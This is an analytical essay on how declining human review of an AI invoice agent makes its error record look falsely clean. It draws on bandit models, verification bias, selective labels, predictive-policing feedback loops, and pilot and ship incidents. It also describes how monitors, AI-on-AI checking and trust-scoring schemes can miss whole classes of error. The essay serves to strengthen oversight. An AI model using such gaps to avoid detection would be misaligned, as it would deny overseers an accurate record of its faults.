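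Economists know this trap from "bandit" problems, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and can learn about a machine only by playing it. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) applies the idea to a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price and learns from whether customers buy. It shows that even a seller who follows the best possible policy, taking future profits into account, may never learn the truth about demand.

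Sellers who consider only the next sale can also stop learning about demand. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) analyses a seller who knows that one of two demand curves is correct. The seller offers each customer the price with the highest expected profit under current beliefs, then updates those beliefs. Companies commonly use variants of this method. In one of the paper's examples, half of customers buy at a price of 1 under either curve. Sales at that price provide no evidence about which curve is correct, so a seller whose prices settle there stops learning even though sales continue.

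Leaving an invoice unchecked is similarly uninformative, because the log looks the same whether the agent is good or bad. Complaints still provide some evidence, but not about silent errors. Harrison and colleagues found that the seller can avoid this problem by slightly changing the method to use only prices at which the two curves predict clearly different sales. The seller's beliefs then approach the truth exponentially fast. The researchers also proved that, under two modified policies, the expected total shortfall compared with a seller who knew the right curve from the start stays below a fixed limit, no matter how many customers arrive.

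Valuing information makes the trap less likely but doesn't always remove it. *Choosing a Good Toolkit II* (Francetich and Kreps, 2023) points out that a decision maker who values future rewards less than present ones always has some chance of settling on an inferior option, and of being right to do so by their own standards. This holds for bandit problems in which each option reveals nothing about the others. A finance manager who has to meet this quarter's budget may discount the future heavily. The classic models also assume that the options never change, but a supplier can update an AI agent overnight. Evidence about the agent then goes out of date, which is a reason to keep gathering it for longer than these models imply.

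### When the reviewer doesn't bear the loss

In the invoice example so far, the company both pays for the checks and bears the losses. For the clerk, a check takes effort, and a missed error may lead to no more than an awkward conversation. If a check is as unwelcome to the clerk as losing $2, and a missed error as unwelcome as losing $50, checking is worthwhile for the clerk only when the error rate is above 5%, ten times the company's threshold. Between 0.5% and 5%, a clerk who acts in their own interest will stop checking even though the company would want them to continue.

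*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes this kind of mismatch as a main cause of overreliance on AI. In its model, people accept the AI's recommendation if thinking takes a lot of effort or being right earns them little, even when their own judgment would have given a better result. Making the AI more accurate or training people better won't solve this alone. A company could reward careful checking, but to set the right reward it would need to know how much effort a check takes and how accurate the person is without help. According to the paper, both are hard to observe and vary between people and tasks.

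Improving an AI can make people put in less effort. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) showed this with a simple model in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. An employer has an AI that finds the best course of action with probability E and otherwise finds nothing. An employee can also search, but searching harder is more burdensome. If the AI has the final say, the employee's search matters only when the AI finds nothing, so the benefit of searching is proportional to 1 − E and falls as the AI improves. Employees work harder if they have the final say, but even then, having a good AI suggestion to fall back on reduces their effort.

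For one simple cost function, and an employee who wants exactly what the employer wants, effort under AI authority is 1 − E, where E is the chance that the AI succeeds. The chance of a good decision is then E + (1 − E)². This is 100% with a useless AI, because the employee does all the work, 75% with an AI that succeeds half the time, and 100% with a perfect one. An employer who can't get a near-perfect AI may therefore prefer a worse one, or one whose suggestions employees dislike enough to do their own research. Athey and colleagues call these "unreliable" and "antagonistic" AI. They also give conditions under which a better AI is always preferable, such as when employees' effort doesn't respond much to the AI's quality.

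The AI in their basic model either finds the right answer or returns nothing, so all its failures are visible. A clerk who has put in little effort gets no such cue when an invoice agent makes a mistake. The model may therefore understate the harm from reduced effort when errors are silent.

### The recruiter experiment

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested how better AI affected 181 professional recruiters. In the paper's model, which resembles the cost rule, recruiters investigate an applicant only if the AI's assessment leaves enough doubt to justify the effort. A more accurate AI leaves doubt about fewer applicants, so recruiters may miss mistakes they would have caught with a worse one.

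Each recruiter judged 44 applicants for a software job on mathematical ability alone. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, and so knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked without AI. The others received recommendations that were right about 75%, about 85% or almost 100% of the time, and they knew which kind they had. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback, and the other 32 counted toward a bonus of up to $20. The results below cover only those 32 applications, are adjusted for differences between recruiters, and exclude 19 people who failed an attention check.

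| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI made slightly more correct decisions than those with the 85% AI, but the difference of one percentage point could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). On the ten-point scale, which also accounts for recruiters' confidence, the difference was borderline significant (p ≈ 0.05). The effect on time was much clearer, with recruiters spending longer on each application when they had the 75% AI. Those with the 85% AI spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, so it is more accurate to say that the worse AI made people more attentive than that the better one made them less so. Clicks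 hardly differed, so a log of which parts of an application each recruiter opened would have shown almost none of the extra attention.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. He points out that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the percentage. Recruiters read that the better AI had been performing "very well" and had made "a few" mistakes, and that the worse one had been performing "well" and had made "some". If the wording made the difference, an employer could keep the better AI and describe it more cautiously. Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives might also help. The bonus was at most 63 cents for each application that counted, far less than a bad hire would cost an employer.

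Collins also notes that the 85% AI would have done much better alone. Recruiters' overrides led to a net loss of about 11 correct decisions in every hundred. Even recruiters with the near-perfect AI got 15% of their decisions wrong, although they had read that it was right more than 99% of the time. The cost rule assumes that a review can only help. If reviewers also overturn correct work, a check is worth less than the rule implies, and it can do harm even when it takes no effort.

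Collins concludes that employers should take people off simple prediction tasks like this one. That seems right for the recruiters in the experiment, but the advice depends on knowing that the AI is right 85% of the time. Dell'Acqua knew this only because every applicant had a test score. An employer without such scores would have little to compare the AI with except the recruiters' own judgments, and would lose those too by taking the recruiters off the task.

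## How unchecked work makes a record look better than it is

Few organisations have correct answers to check against, like the test scores in the recruiter experiment, so they can count only the silent errors that their own reviews catch. Simple arithmetic shows how much this can distort the record.

### The formula

A silent error gets into the log only if the agent makes it, someone checks that invoice, and the check finds the fault. If the clerks' choice of invoices has nothing to do with which ones are faulty, the three probabilities multiply:

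expected recorded error rate = p × m × d

Here p is the true error rate, m is the check rate, and d is the probability that a check detects an error. The expected found-per-check rate is p × d, which does not depend on m.

Both formulas assume that clerks never report an error that isn't there. Surveys for disease in cattle herds usually make the same assumption. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) explains that these surveys can do so because someone investigates every positive result until it proves true or false. A company could likewise have a second clerk check each reported error.

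Suppose the invoice agent gets 1% of its 10,000 monthly invoices wrong all year, and all these errors are silent. In the spring, clerks check every invoice and find 80% of the errors. By winter they check 2% of invoices and, for the reasons in the earlier sections, find only 40% of the errors in those.

| | Spring | Winter |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the agent makes | 100 | 100 |
| Invoices checked | 10,000 | 200 |
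| Detection probability | 80% | 40% |
| Errors found, on average | 80 | 0.8 |
| Errors that get through | 20 | 99.2 |
| Recorded error rate | 0.8% | 0.008% |
| Found-per-check rate | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The recorded error rate falls a hundredfold although the agent hasn't changed. Checking fewer items accounts for a factor of 50, and reading them less carefully for a factor of 2. The chance that 200 checks all find nothing is (1 − 0.01 × 0.4)^200, so the clerks find no errors in about 45% of winter months. The recorded rate of 0.008% is the same as it would be if the agent had cut its errors from 100 a month to one and the clerks still checked everything as carefully as in the spring.

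The recorded error rate also has a ceiling of m × d, which it reaches when the agent gets everything wrong. In winter this ceiling is 0.8%. An agent that botched every invoice would then have the same recorded error rate as the agent that got one in a hundred wrong in the spring. (In practice, suppliers would complain long before that.)

The ceiling matters for any rule that is triggered when the recorded rate crosses a threshold, such as the automatic demotion that Weber and Taneja propose. Their correction rate counts all outputs, including those nobody reviewed. This makes no difference at the lower tiers, where people review every output. But if people at the top tier reviewed 5% of outputs and caught 80% of the faults in those, the correction rate could never exceed 4%, and a demotion threshold of 5% would never be reached.

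The check rate can fall without anyone deciding to cut reviews. If the company's clerks keep checking 200 invoices a month while the agent's workload grows from 10,000 to 100,000, the recorded error rate falls by a factor of ten. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that the share of work people can verify will shrink towards zero across the economy, because companies can scale up AI labour like an industrial product, while human oversight depends on people's time.

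Companies may respond by having AI systems check each other. This can bring the measured check rate back to 100%, but the paper warns that a checker with the same weaknesses as the agent will miss the same errors. If both misread a tax rule in the same way, d is close to zero for those errors however many invoices the checker reviews, and the log would show complete checking and almost no faults.

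### What a clean month rules out

A month in which clerks find nothing still limits how bad the agent can plausibly be. Each check of a randomly chosen invoice finds a fault with probability p × d, so n checks all find nothing with probability (1 − p × d)^n. Meletis and colleagues give the same expression for a disease survey, with the sensitivity of the test in place of d. The usual convention is to rule out any error rate that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. For small error rates, this gives an upper limit of about

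p = 3 / (n × d)

because (1 − p × d)^n is roughly e^(−n × p × d), and e^(−3) is about 5%.

The medical version, 3/n, is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons when some were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations. After 100 operations without a death, the risk of death could still be as high as 3%. The rule assumes that every event is noticed. Clerks miss faults, so the company has to multiply the number of checks by d, the share of faults they catch. Its 200 winter checks are equivalent to 80 perfect ones, and a clean month rules out only error rates above 3.75%.

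The agent's error rate could therefore be almost four times as high as it is, and a month in which the clerks found no faults would still not be surprising. To rule out an error rate of 1%, clerks who find 40% of faults would need to make about 750 checks without finding one, which is nearly four months' work at the winter rate. If they found 80%, they would need 375. A company that doesn't know its clerks' detection probability, d, can say only that p × d is probably below 1.5%. If the clerks find one fault in ten, the error rate, p, could be as high as 15%.

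*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses an example that Hanley and Lippman-Hand devised in 1983. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue show up on scans. It causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in its first 167 patients. By the rule of three, its risk could still be 1.8%, twelve times that of the old one. If the two were equally risky, there would be a 78% chance of no reactions in 167 patients, so the clean result is hardly a reason to switch.

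An upper limit is a poor substitute for an estimate, though. Winkler and his co-authors became interested in the question when the newborn daughter of one of them tested positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. They needed the test's false-positive rate to work out the chance that she had the disorder. That chance was 1.8% using the rule-of-three limit and 5.3% using their best estimate of the rate, so the limit understated the danger to the child. A finance manager who treated 3.75% as the agent's actual error rate would instead overstate the risk, and might order full checking after a month in which nobody found an error.

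### Counting unchecked tasks as successes

Statistical methods for estimating an error rate can't correct for a log that counts unchecked invoices as correct. A common Bayesian method represents beliefs about the rate by a Beta distribution with two parameters, a and b, which act as imaginary past counts of errors and correct tasks. After r errors in n further tasks, the parameters become a + r and b + n − r, and the estimated error rate becomes (a + r) / (a + b + n). An analyst who wants to start without an opinion often sets both parameters to 1, which makes every error rate from 0 to 100% equally likely beforehand.

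Two analysts could use this method on the same winter log and get results that differ by a factor of more than a hundred, if one counts every invoice without a logged error as a success and the other counts only the invoices that clerks checked and allows for the clerks' 40% detection probability. The table shows a typical year in which the winter arrangements applied throughout and ten errors were found.

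| | Counts unchecked invoices as correct | Counts only checks |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate after one clean month | 0.01% | 1.2% |
| 95% upper limit | 0.03% | 3.7% |
| Estimate after a year with ten errors found | 0.009% | 1.1% |
| 95% upper limit | 0.014% | 1.8% |

The true error rate is 1%. An analyst who counts only checked work starts out very uncertain and gets closer to that rate as checks accumulate. An analyst who also counts unchecked work as correct becomes more confident every month in an estimate about a hundred times too low, because the growing volume of unchecked work narrows the estimate's range without adding any information.

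*SAFEFLOW* (2025), a framework for controlling what information AI agents may read and act on, already proposes a method of this kind. It lets an agent earn a higher trust level through compliant behaviour. It starts from the same neutral assumption, considers the last 100 operations, and requires a trust score above a threshold such as 0.98. It also weights operations by how sensitive the information is. Without these weights, and with the average of the distribution as the score, an agent with no recorded violations in 100 operations would score 0.99, and one with a single violation would still just pass. Software monitors every logged action to see whether it serves the user's task, so the check rate should be high. But if the monitor can't recognise a certain kind of violation, each instance would count as compliance and raise the agent's score.

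Counting only checked work leaves the analyst with little data, so the starting assumption strongly affects the result. Winkler and colleagues show that several assumptions statisticians regard as neutral put the 95% limit on the new contrast agent's risk anywhere between almost zero and 1.8%. They also point out that these assumptions are unrealistic. Giving every rate equal weight, for example, means believing beforehand that the risk is as likely to be above 50% as below it. They recommend basing the starting assumption on existing knowledge instead.

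For the invoice company, that would be the spring, when clerks checked 10,000 invoices and found 80 errors. An analyst who starts from those results, and knows the detection probability then and now, estimates the error rate at about 1.01%. After a clean winter month, the estimate falls to about 1.00%. The 200 hasty checks add very little evidence to the 10,000 careful ones, so the manager has almost no reason to think better of the agent. This assumes that the agent and the invoices are the same as in the spring. The estimate also benefits from starting with a fully checked record. If that record had been inflated, the analyst would have carried the inflation into every later estimate.

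### When the checked tasks aren't typical

The calculations so far assume that clerks choose which invoices to check without regard to whether they are faulty. But offices usually check large payments, new suppliers, or invoices that the agent has marked as uncertain, because these checks find more errors for the same effort. The checked invoices are therefore not representative of the rest.

Medical researchers have the same problem, called verification bias, when they evaluate a diagnostic test. They compare the test with a more reliable procedure, such as a biopsy, but patients with a normal test result seldom get one. The cases that the test missed are rarely discovered, so the test seems better at finding disease than it is.

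*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example of 500 patients scanned for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Among the patients who have a biopsy, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

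Begg and Greenes published a correction for this in 1983, which applies the cancer rate among the biopsied patients in each group to the whole group. Two-thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal scans had cancer, which suggests about 67 cancers among all 100. One-eighth of the biopsied patients with normal scans had it, which suggests 50 among all 400. By this estimate, the scan detected 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%, which is lower than the uncorrected share. The share of healthy patients with a normal scan rises from 58% to 91%. Catalog of Bias' *Partial reference bias* notes that the size and direction of the bias are generally hard to predict.

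Now suppose the invoice agent marks 400 of its 10,000 invoices as uncertain. It gets 40 of these wrong, and 60 of the other 9,600. Clerks check all the marked invoices and 96 of the others, and for simplicity they catch every error in the invoices they check. They find all 40 errors among the marked invoices and, on average, 0.6 of the 60 among the others.

The agent marked 40% of its errors as uncertain, but in the record it appears to have marked nearly 99%. A manager who believes the higher figure will conclude that unmarked invoices hardly need checking, and 60 errors a month will get through. The recorded error rate is 0.4%, less than half the true 1%. The rate of errors found per check is 8%, eight times the true rate, because most of the checks went to the invoices most likely to be faulty. Clerks checked one in a hundred unmarked invoices, so the correction multiplies the 0.6 errors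 found among them by 100. Adding the 40 marked errors gives the correct total of 100.

This correction works only on average. In 55% of months, the clerks find no errors among the 96 unmarked invoices, and the corrected estimate is 40 errors in total. If they find one, the estimate is 140, and if they find two, it is 240. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in their example. The corrected detection rate would be 77% if two of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer, 87% if one did, and 100% if none did.

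They also simulated studies of 5,000 patients in which 10% had the definitive procedure, most of them patients with high test scores. The corrected results were right on average but varied about as much as results from a study of only 100 patients who all had the procedure. People check the tasks that seem safe least often, and good automation makes few errors on those tasks, so companies should expect the same instability in their corrected error rates.

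The correction also assumes that, within each group, the verified cases resemble the unverified ones, which statisticians call "missing at random". This assumption fails if doctors order a biopsy after a normal scan only when a patient has other worrying symptoms, or if a clerk opens an unmarked invoice because the supplier has caused trouble before. If the company records the clerk's reason, it can treat invoices from such suppliers as a separate group, but it can't correct for a hunch that nobody wrote down.

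The estimate can change considerably with the assumption about why some cases were checked and others weren't. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) applies several methods to data on 2,688 patients who had a heart scan. Only 471 of them then had angiography, the invasive procedure that settles whether a patient has coronary artery disease. Among those 471, the scan detected 97.5% of cases. The Begg and Greenes correction lowers this to 81.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 93%. Another method, which allows for the possibility that the decision to verify depended on whether the patient was actually ill, gives 71.2%. All the estimates depend heavily on 44 patients who had angiography after a negative scan, five of whom had the disease.

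One way to avoid the assumption is to know each task's chance of a check, because chance then decides which tasks people check. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, use this in a system that decides which AI decisions to send to an expert. It divides each error that the expert finds by the probability that the system would send that decision for review. An error among decisions with a 1% chance of review therefore counts as 100 errors. Every decision needs some chance of a review, or errors among the rest will never count at all. The method also assumes that the expert catches every error. If experts caught 40% of them, the weighted total would come out at 40% of the truth, however well the system chose its cases. (How to draw such samples is the subject of "Random audits that keep the record informative".)

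### When a decision hides its own result

A company can usually go back and check an invoice it skipped, but some missing results can't be recovered because a decision prevented them from occurring. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail. Researchers can see whether a defendant fails to return to court only if the judge released that defendant. The released defendants aren't a random sample, and judges may have noticed things about them that aren't in the data.

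In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering this problem as a graduate student advising a company that made small loans. When a loan officer accepted an applicant the AI recommended rejecting, the company could use repayment data to check who was right, but it had no such data when the officer rejected an applicant the AI recommended accepting, because no loan was made.

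Lakkaraju and colleagues compare decision makers by failure rate and acceptance rate. The failure rate is the number of bad outcomes divided by all cases, including those where no outcome could occur. Observing less can lower it, as with the recorded error rate. For example, a judge who jails everyone has a failure rate of zero. They therefore report it with the acceptance rate, the share of cases in which the outcome could be observed. The equivalent for an AI agent would be to report its recorded error rate only together with the check rate.

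They also judge an algorithm against the decision maker with the highest acceptance rate, whose cases leave the fewest outcomes unknown. D'Amour says that Ben-Michael and colleagues have since improved on this by combining data from two groups of decision makers in a randomised trial. Even so, they can calculate only a range for how well an AI would do on its own. With just one comparison group, the width of that range is proportional to the share of cases that people rejected and the AI would have accepted.

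The same reasoning gives a wide range for invoices. Suppose clerks check 200 of 10,000 invoices without missing any errors, and find one wrong invoice. If nobody knows how the clerks chose the 200, the other 9,800 could all be correct or all be wrong. From the log alone, the error rate across all 10,000 could be anywhere from 0.01% to 98.01%. The company can narrow this range only by learning how the clerks chose the invoices or by checking more of them.

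Selective labels also affect the errors that clerks report. When a clerk rejects the agent's proposal and books the invoice differently, the log records an agent error. Nobody sees what would have happened if the proposal had gone through, so a mistaken correction looks the same as a justified one. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests filling in some missing outcomes by assuming that experts who decide consistently are right. This may be reasonable for experts who examine each case, but clerks who approve nearly everything without reading it are also consistent, and the method would count their approvals as proof that the agent was right.

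### The loop, month by month

So far the check rate has been a given, but in the trust loop it depends on the record. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the effect, though no company is known to use this exact rule. Each month, the finance manager sets the next month's check rate at 100 times the recorded error rate, up to 100%. If 0.5% of all invoices had a recorded error this month, clerks will check 50% next month. The rule looks prudent because more recorded errors lead to more checks.

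With 10,000 invoices a month, the rule means that every error found pays for 100 checks in the following month. If the true error rate is 1% and clerks find 80% of the faults they look at, those 100 checks find 0.8 errors on average. Each error found thus leads to fewer than one new find, and the checking dies out gradually:

| Months since full checking | Check rate | Errors found | Errors that get through | Recorded error rate |
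|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80 | 20 | 0.80% |
| 3 | 51% | 41 | 59 | 0.41% |
| 6 | 26% | 21 | 79 | 0.21% |
| 12 | 7% | 5.5 | 94.5 | 0.055% |

The clerks in this model are as careful in the last month as in the first, and the agent makes the same 100 errors throughout. The manager chose the wrong number to go by. Chance makes the rule perform worse than the averages in the table. Once a month passes with no errors found, the check rate drops to zero and stays there, because clerks who check nothing can't find the error that would restart the checking.

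If the manager uses the found-per-check rate instead, the check rate settles at 80% after the first month. The formula for next month's checks is then 100 × p × d, which doesn't contain this month's check rate, so a cut in checking can't cause another one. The formula still contains the detection probability, so if the clerks began to skim and found only 40% of faults, the check rate would drop to 40%. It would go no lower unless they became even more careless.

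The rule based on the recorded error rate can restore full checking if the agent gets much worse. Suppose that after 12 months, with the check rate down to 7%, a software update triples the true error rate to 3%. At a detection probability of 0.8, each error found now leads the clerks to find 2.4 the next month. The check rate rises to 16%, 40% and 95%, and full checking returns after four months. In the meantime about 820 errors get through, compared with 240 if the clerks had checked everything.

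If the clerks find only 30% of faults by the time of the update, checking never recovers. They then find an average of 0.9 errors per hundred checks, so the check rate keeps falling by a tenth every month even though the agent's error rate has tripled. The recorded error rate rises only from 0.055% to 0.062% before it resumes its decline. This rule responds to a worse agent only if the true error rate exceeds 1 / (100 × d), where d is the share of faults the clerks find. The threshold rises as clerks read less carefully, from 1.25% if they find 80% of faults to 3.3% if they find 30%.

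Visible errors keep the check rate from falling to zero. If a tenth of the agent's errors lead to a complaint, the company learns of 10 errors a month without checking anything, and these alone are enough to keep the check rate at 10%. With p back at 1% and d at 0.8, next month's check rate is 10% plus 0.72 times this month's, and it settles near 36%. The company then learns of about 36 errors a month and misses about 64 silent ones. If only one error in fifty were visible, the check rate would settle near 9%. Visible errors can also restore full checking among the careless clerks. When the true error rate triples and a tenth of errors remain visible, full checking returns in about five months even at a detection probability of 0.3. This requires the new errors to be as visible as the old ones, and they might not be if, for example, an update introduced a subtle mistake in tax codes.

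The published model most similar to this one is about police patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that sends officers to wherever past records show the most crime. Officers add the incidents they discover to those records, but they can discover incidents only where they patrol. In the paper's model, one officer is sent to either of two regions, and each discovery makes a return to that region more likely. If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to one region and 11% of visits to the other, the officer eventually goes only to the second. In a simulation with estimates of drug use in two Oakland neighbourhoods, the one with more drug use should have received 56.7% of patrols but ended up with all of them. Adding incidents that residents reported, which correspond to visible errors, reduced the distortion but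 didn't remove it.

A company that runs two AI agents could fall into the same pattern if it divided its clerks' time according to how many errors they had found in each agent's work. The clerks would gradually come to check only the agent with the slightly higher error rate. The other would have a spotless record, and the manager might give it more responsibility because of a small initial difference.

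Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discounting discoveries in places that police visit often. If 90% of patrols go to one region, they ignore 90% of the incidents that officers discover there, and the simulated patrols then move towards the right shares. Dividing errors found by invoices checked would have a similar effect for the two agents. But the police model assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go, and Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction may fail if they don't. Similarly, if clerks trusted one agent more and skimmed its invoices, they would find too few errors per check, and dividing by the number of checks wouldn't correct that.

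## Evidence from cockpits and driver assistance

The trust loop can happen in practice only if people check less as they gain experience with a system and the errors they miss stay out of the record. Pilots and drivers are good subjects for testing this because they supervise automation for hours at a time and researchers can film them. But much of the commonly cited evidence doesn't test either condition. A pilot who overlooks a warning light, for example, may have been just as inattentive years ago. Researchers have to observe the same people early and late to see whether attention declines with experience. To see whether a record is misleading, they also have to compare it with information that doesn't come from the people who did the monitoring.

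### What airline pilots watch

An airliner's autopilot works in modes, such as climbing to a set altitude or following a planned descent, and it can change mode without a command from the pilots. Short labels on the main display show which mode is active. In a study published in 2007, Nadine Sarter and her colleagues tracked the eye movements of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour flight in a full simulator, which included several events that made the automation hard to follow. The pilots watched basic values such as speed and altitude much more than the mode labels. They often failed to verify modes they had selected or to notice when the automation changed mode. Sometimes they looked at a label without working out what it meant for the flight.

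*Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, by Mumaw and Billman, cites this study as evidence that operators can look at an indication without being aware of it. Mumaw and Billman add that operators can also be aware of things they never looked at directly. Eye tracking therefore has the same weakness as the log of opened readings in the life-support experiment.

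The pilots' priorities weren't obviously wrong. Altitude shows what the aircraft is doing, while a mode label shows only what the automation is set to do, so a pilot who watches the altitude will usually discover a wrong mode, though perhaps late. Some of the misses came from gaps in the pilots' understanding of the automation, which more frequent checks wouldn't have fixed. The researchers observed each pilot for one hour, so we don't know whether these pilots had watched the labels more closely when they were new to the aircraft.

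In *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) investigated what pilots think about while automation flies the aircraft. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, eighteen experienced pilots flew an arrival into New York's Kennedy airport in a 747-400 simulator, using as much automation as they saw fit. From time to time, the researchers asked whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more broadly, or something unrelated.

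The Christian Science Monitor's *Are commercial airliners too automated?* reports on pilots who could let the autopilot steer or steer by hand along a route the computer had chosen. They didn't have more unrelated thoughts when the autopilot steered, and they thought more about the flight as a whole. Their minds wandered when the flight was going smoothly and the automation required no action from them. This is evidence against the idea that more automation always means less attention. It isn't conclusive, because the pilots chose the level of automation themselves and may have handed over the steering when they had planning to do.

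In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) went on to count missed events as well as unrelated thoughts. Airline pilots doing routine monitoring missed 25% of the events they were supposed to catch, according to UC Santa Barbara, Schooler's university. When nothing interrupted them, they reported unrelated thoughts up to half of the time. Monitoring usually gets worse over time in laboratory vigilance tests, but the pilots' monitoring did not. Other tasks, such as talking to air traffic control, kept interrupting it, which limited fatigue but also caused misses. Pilots often let their minds wander when a lapse was unlikely to show, which is roughly what Moray would expect of people who divide their attention sensibly. When no such moment came, their minds wandered anyway and they missed things.

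### Flight 214 and the Royal Majesty

In July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214 approached San Francisco too low and too slowly, hit a seawall short of the runway and broke apart. Three passengers died. The pilot at the controls had changed the autopilot settings without realising that this stopped the automatic throttle from holding the aircraft's speed. The speed fell more than 30 knots below the target, and the three pilots in the cockpit noticed too late to climb away. US investigators concluded that the crew had not monitored the airspeed adequately. They listed reliance on automation as a likely reason, along with fatigue, a heavy workload and the pilots' expectation that the throttle would maintain the speed.

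Flight 214's crew had less than a minute to notice the problem, while the officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty had more than 30 hours to notice theirs. The ship left Bermuda for Boston in June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. It ran aground the next evening about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

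In a letter, the NTSB traced the error to a loose antenna cable. About 52 minutes after departure, the ship's GPS receiver lost its signal and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using speed and heading. The autopilot was not programmed to detect this change, so it kept steering by the estimates and stopped correcting for wind, current and sea, which pushed the ship to the west-southwest. The error grew by about half a mile an hour over the voyage.

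The officers made all the checks their routine required. They plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took the figures from the same GPS receiver that was giving the autopilot wrong positions, so every plot put the ship on course and the checks could not detect the error. A second receiver on the bridge, which used a radio navigation system called Loran-C, had the correct position, and small letters on the GPS display showed that the GPS receiver was only estimating the position.

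Other signs appeared on the last evening. The second officer never saw a buoy he expected to pass, but told the master he had, because the GPS put the ship on track. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal* adds that a lookout reported "blue and white water dead ahead" shortly before the grounding, and that the second officer acknowledged the report but did not act on it. The maritime writer Dennis Bryant says the master boasted to passengers at dinner that night that his ship could never run aground, because it had all the latest electronic equipment.

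This is a very clear example of a misleading record. Some thirty hourly positions in a row agreed with the planned course, and nearly all of them were wrong. It is weaker evidence that trust led the officers to check less over time, because they may have relied on GPS alone since they joined the ship, and nobody recorded how they navigated when the equipment was new.

### Finding errors that crews don't report

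An error appears in an incident report only if the crew notices it and decides to report it. Airlines therefore use two other sources of information that don't depend on the crew doing either.

The first is flight data monitoring. Recorders store speed, height, engine settings and many other values throughout each flight. The airline downloads these data, and software compares them with preset limits, such as a maximum speed at 500 feet above the runway. If a flight exceeds a limit, an analyst examines it, and someone the pilots trust may contact the crew in confidence. International standards require operators of large airliners to run such a programme, although in the United States it is voluntary.

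Software can examine nearly every flight, so the share of flights checked doesn't fall after a good year. This is most clearly useful for detecting unstable approaches, which airlines tell crews to abandon. An approach is unstable if the aircraft isn't at the right speed, on the right path and properly configured by a certain height. Industry analyses have found that crews abandon only about 3% of unstable approaches. Nearly all the rest end in safe landings, so crews have little reason to report them and may think the rule is overcautious. An airline that relied on incident reports would conclude that its crews hardly ever broke the rule.

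The software can find only events that the sensors measure and an analyst has defined in advance. If a crew mishears air traffic control and enters the wrong altitude, the autopilot will fly there without exceeding any limit, so the software will not flag the error. It detects close to 100% of some types of error and none of others, so a month with no flagged events is evidence only about the types it can detect.

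A Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) can catch a misheard altitude because it puts a trained observer in the cockpit's spare seat on a sample of ordinary flights. Researchers at the University of Texas developed the method with airlines in the 1990s. Observers record the difficulties the crew met, the errors it made, whether either pilot responded to them, and what happened next. Crews can decline to take part, the airline promises not to punish anyone for what an observer sees, and the notes contain no names. Afterwards, a panel that includes the airline's pilots reviews the notes and removes any supposed errors that didn't break the airline's procedures.

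These audits show how many errors crews make on flights where nothing goes wrong. Observers have recorded errors on most flights, and in early audits crews didn't respond to roughly half of the errors. Most errors had no consequences, so they would never have led to an incident report. Some were deliberate shortcuts, so the share that crews responded to doesn't measure how likely a crew is to notice an error. But observers see both the errors a crew catches and those it misses, so they can at least estimate that probability, which nobody can do from incident reports.

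Pilots may behave better with an observer sitting behind them, and observers miss some errors. A typical audit also covers only a few hundred flights. Even with a perfect observer, seeing no cases of a particular error in 300 flights rules out only rates above 1%, by the rule of three. LOSA is therefore good at finding common errors that crews have stopped noticing, but poor at finding rare ones.

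### Drivers in their first month

The pilots in these studies already had years of experience when researchers observed them. Researchers have followed drivers from their first day with a system, which comes much closer to testing the loop. The cars had partial automation (Level 2), which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary.

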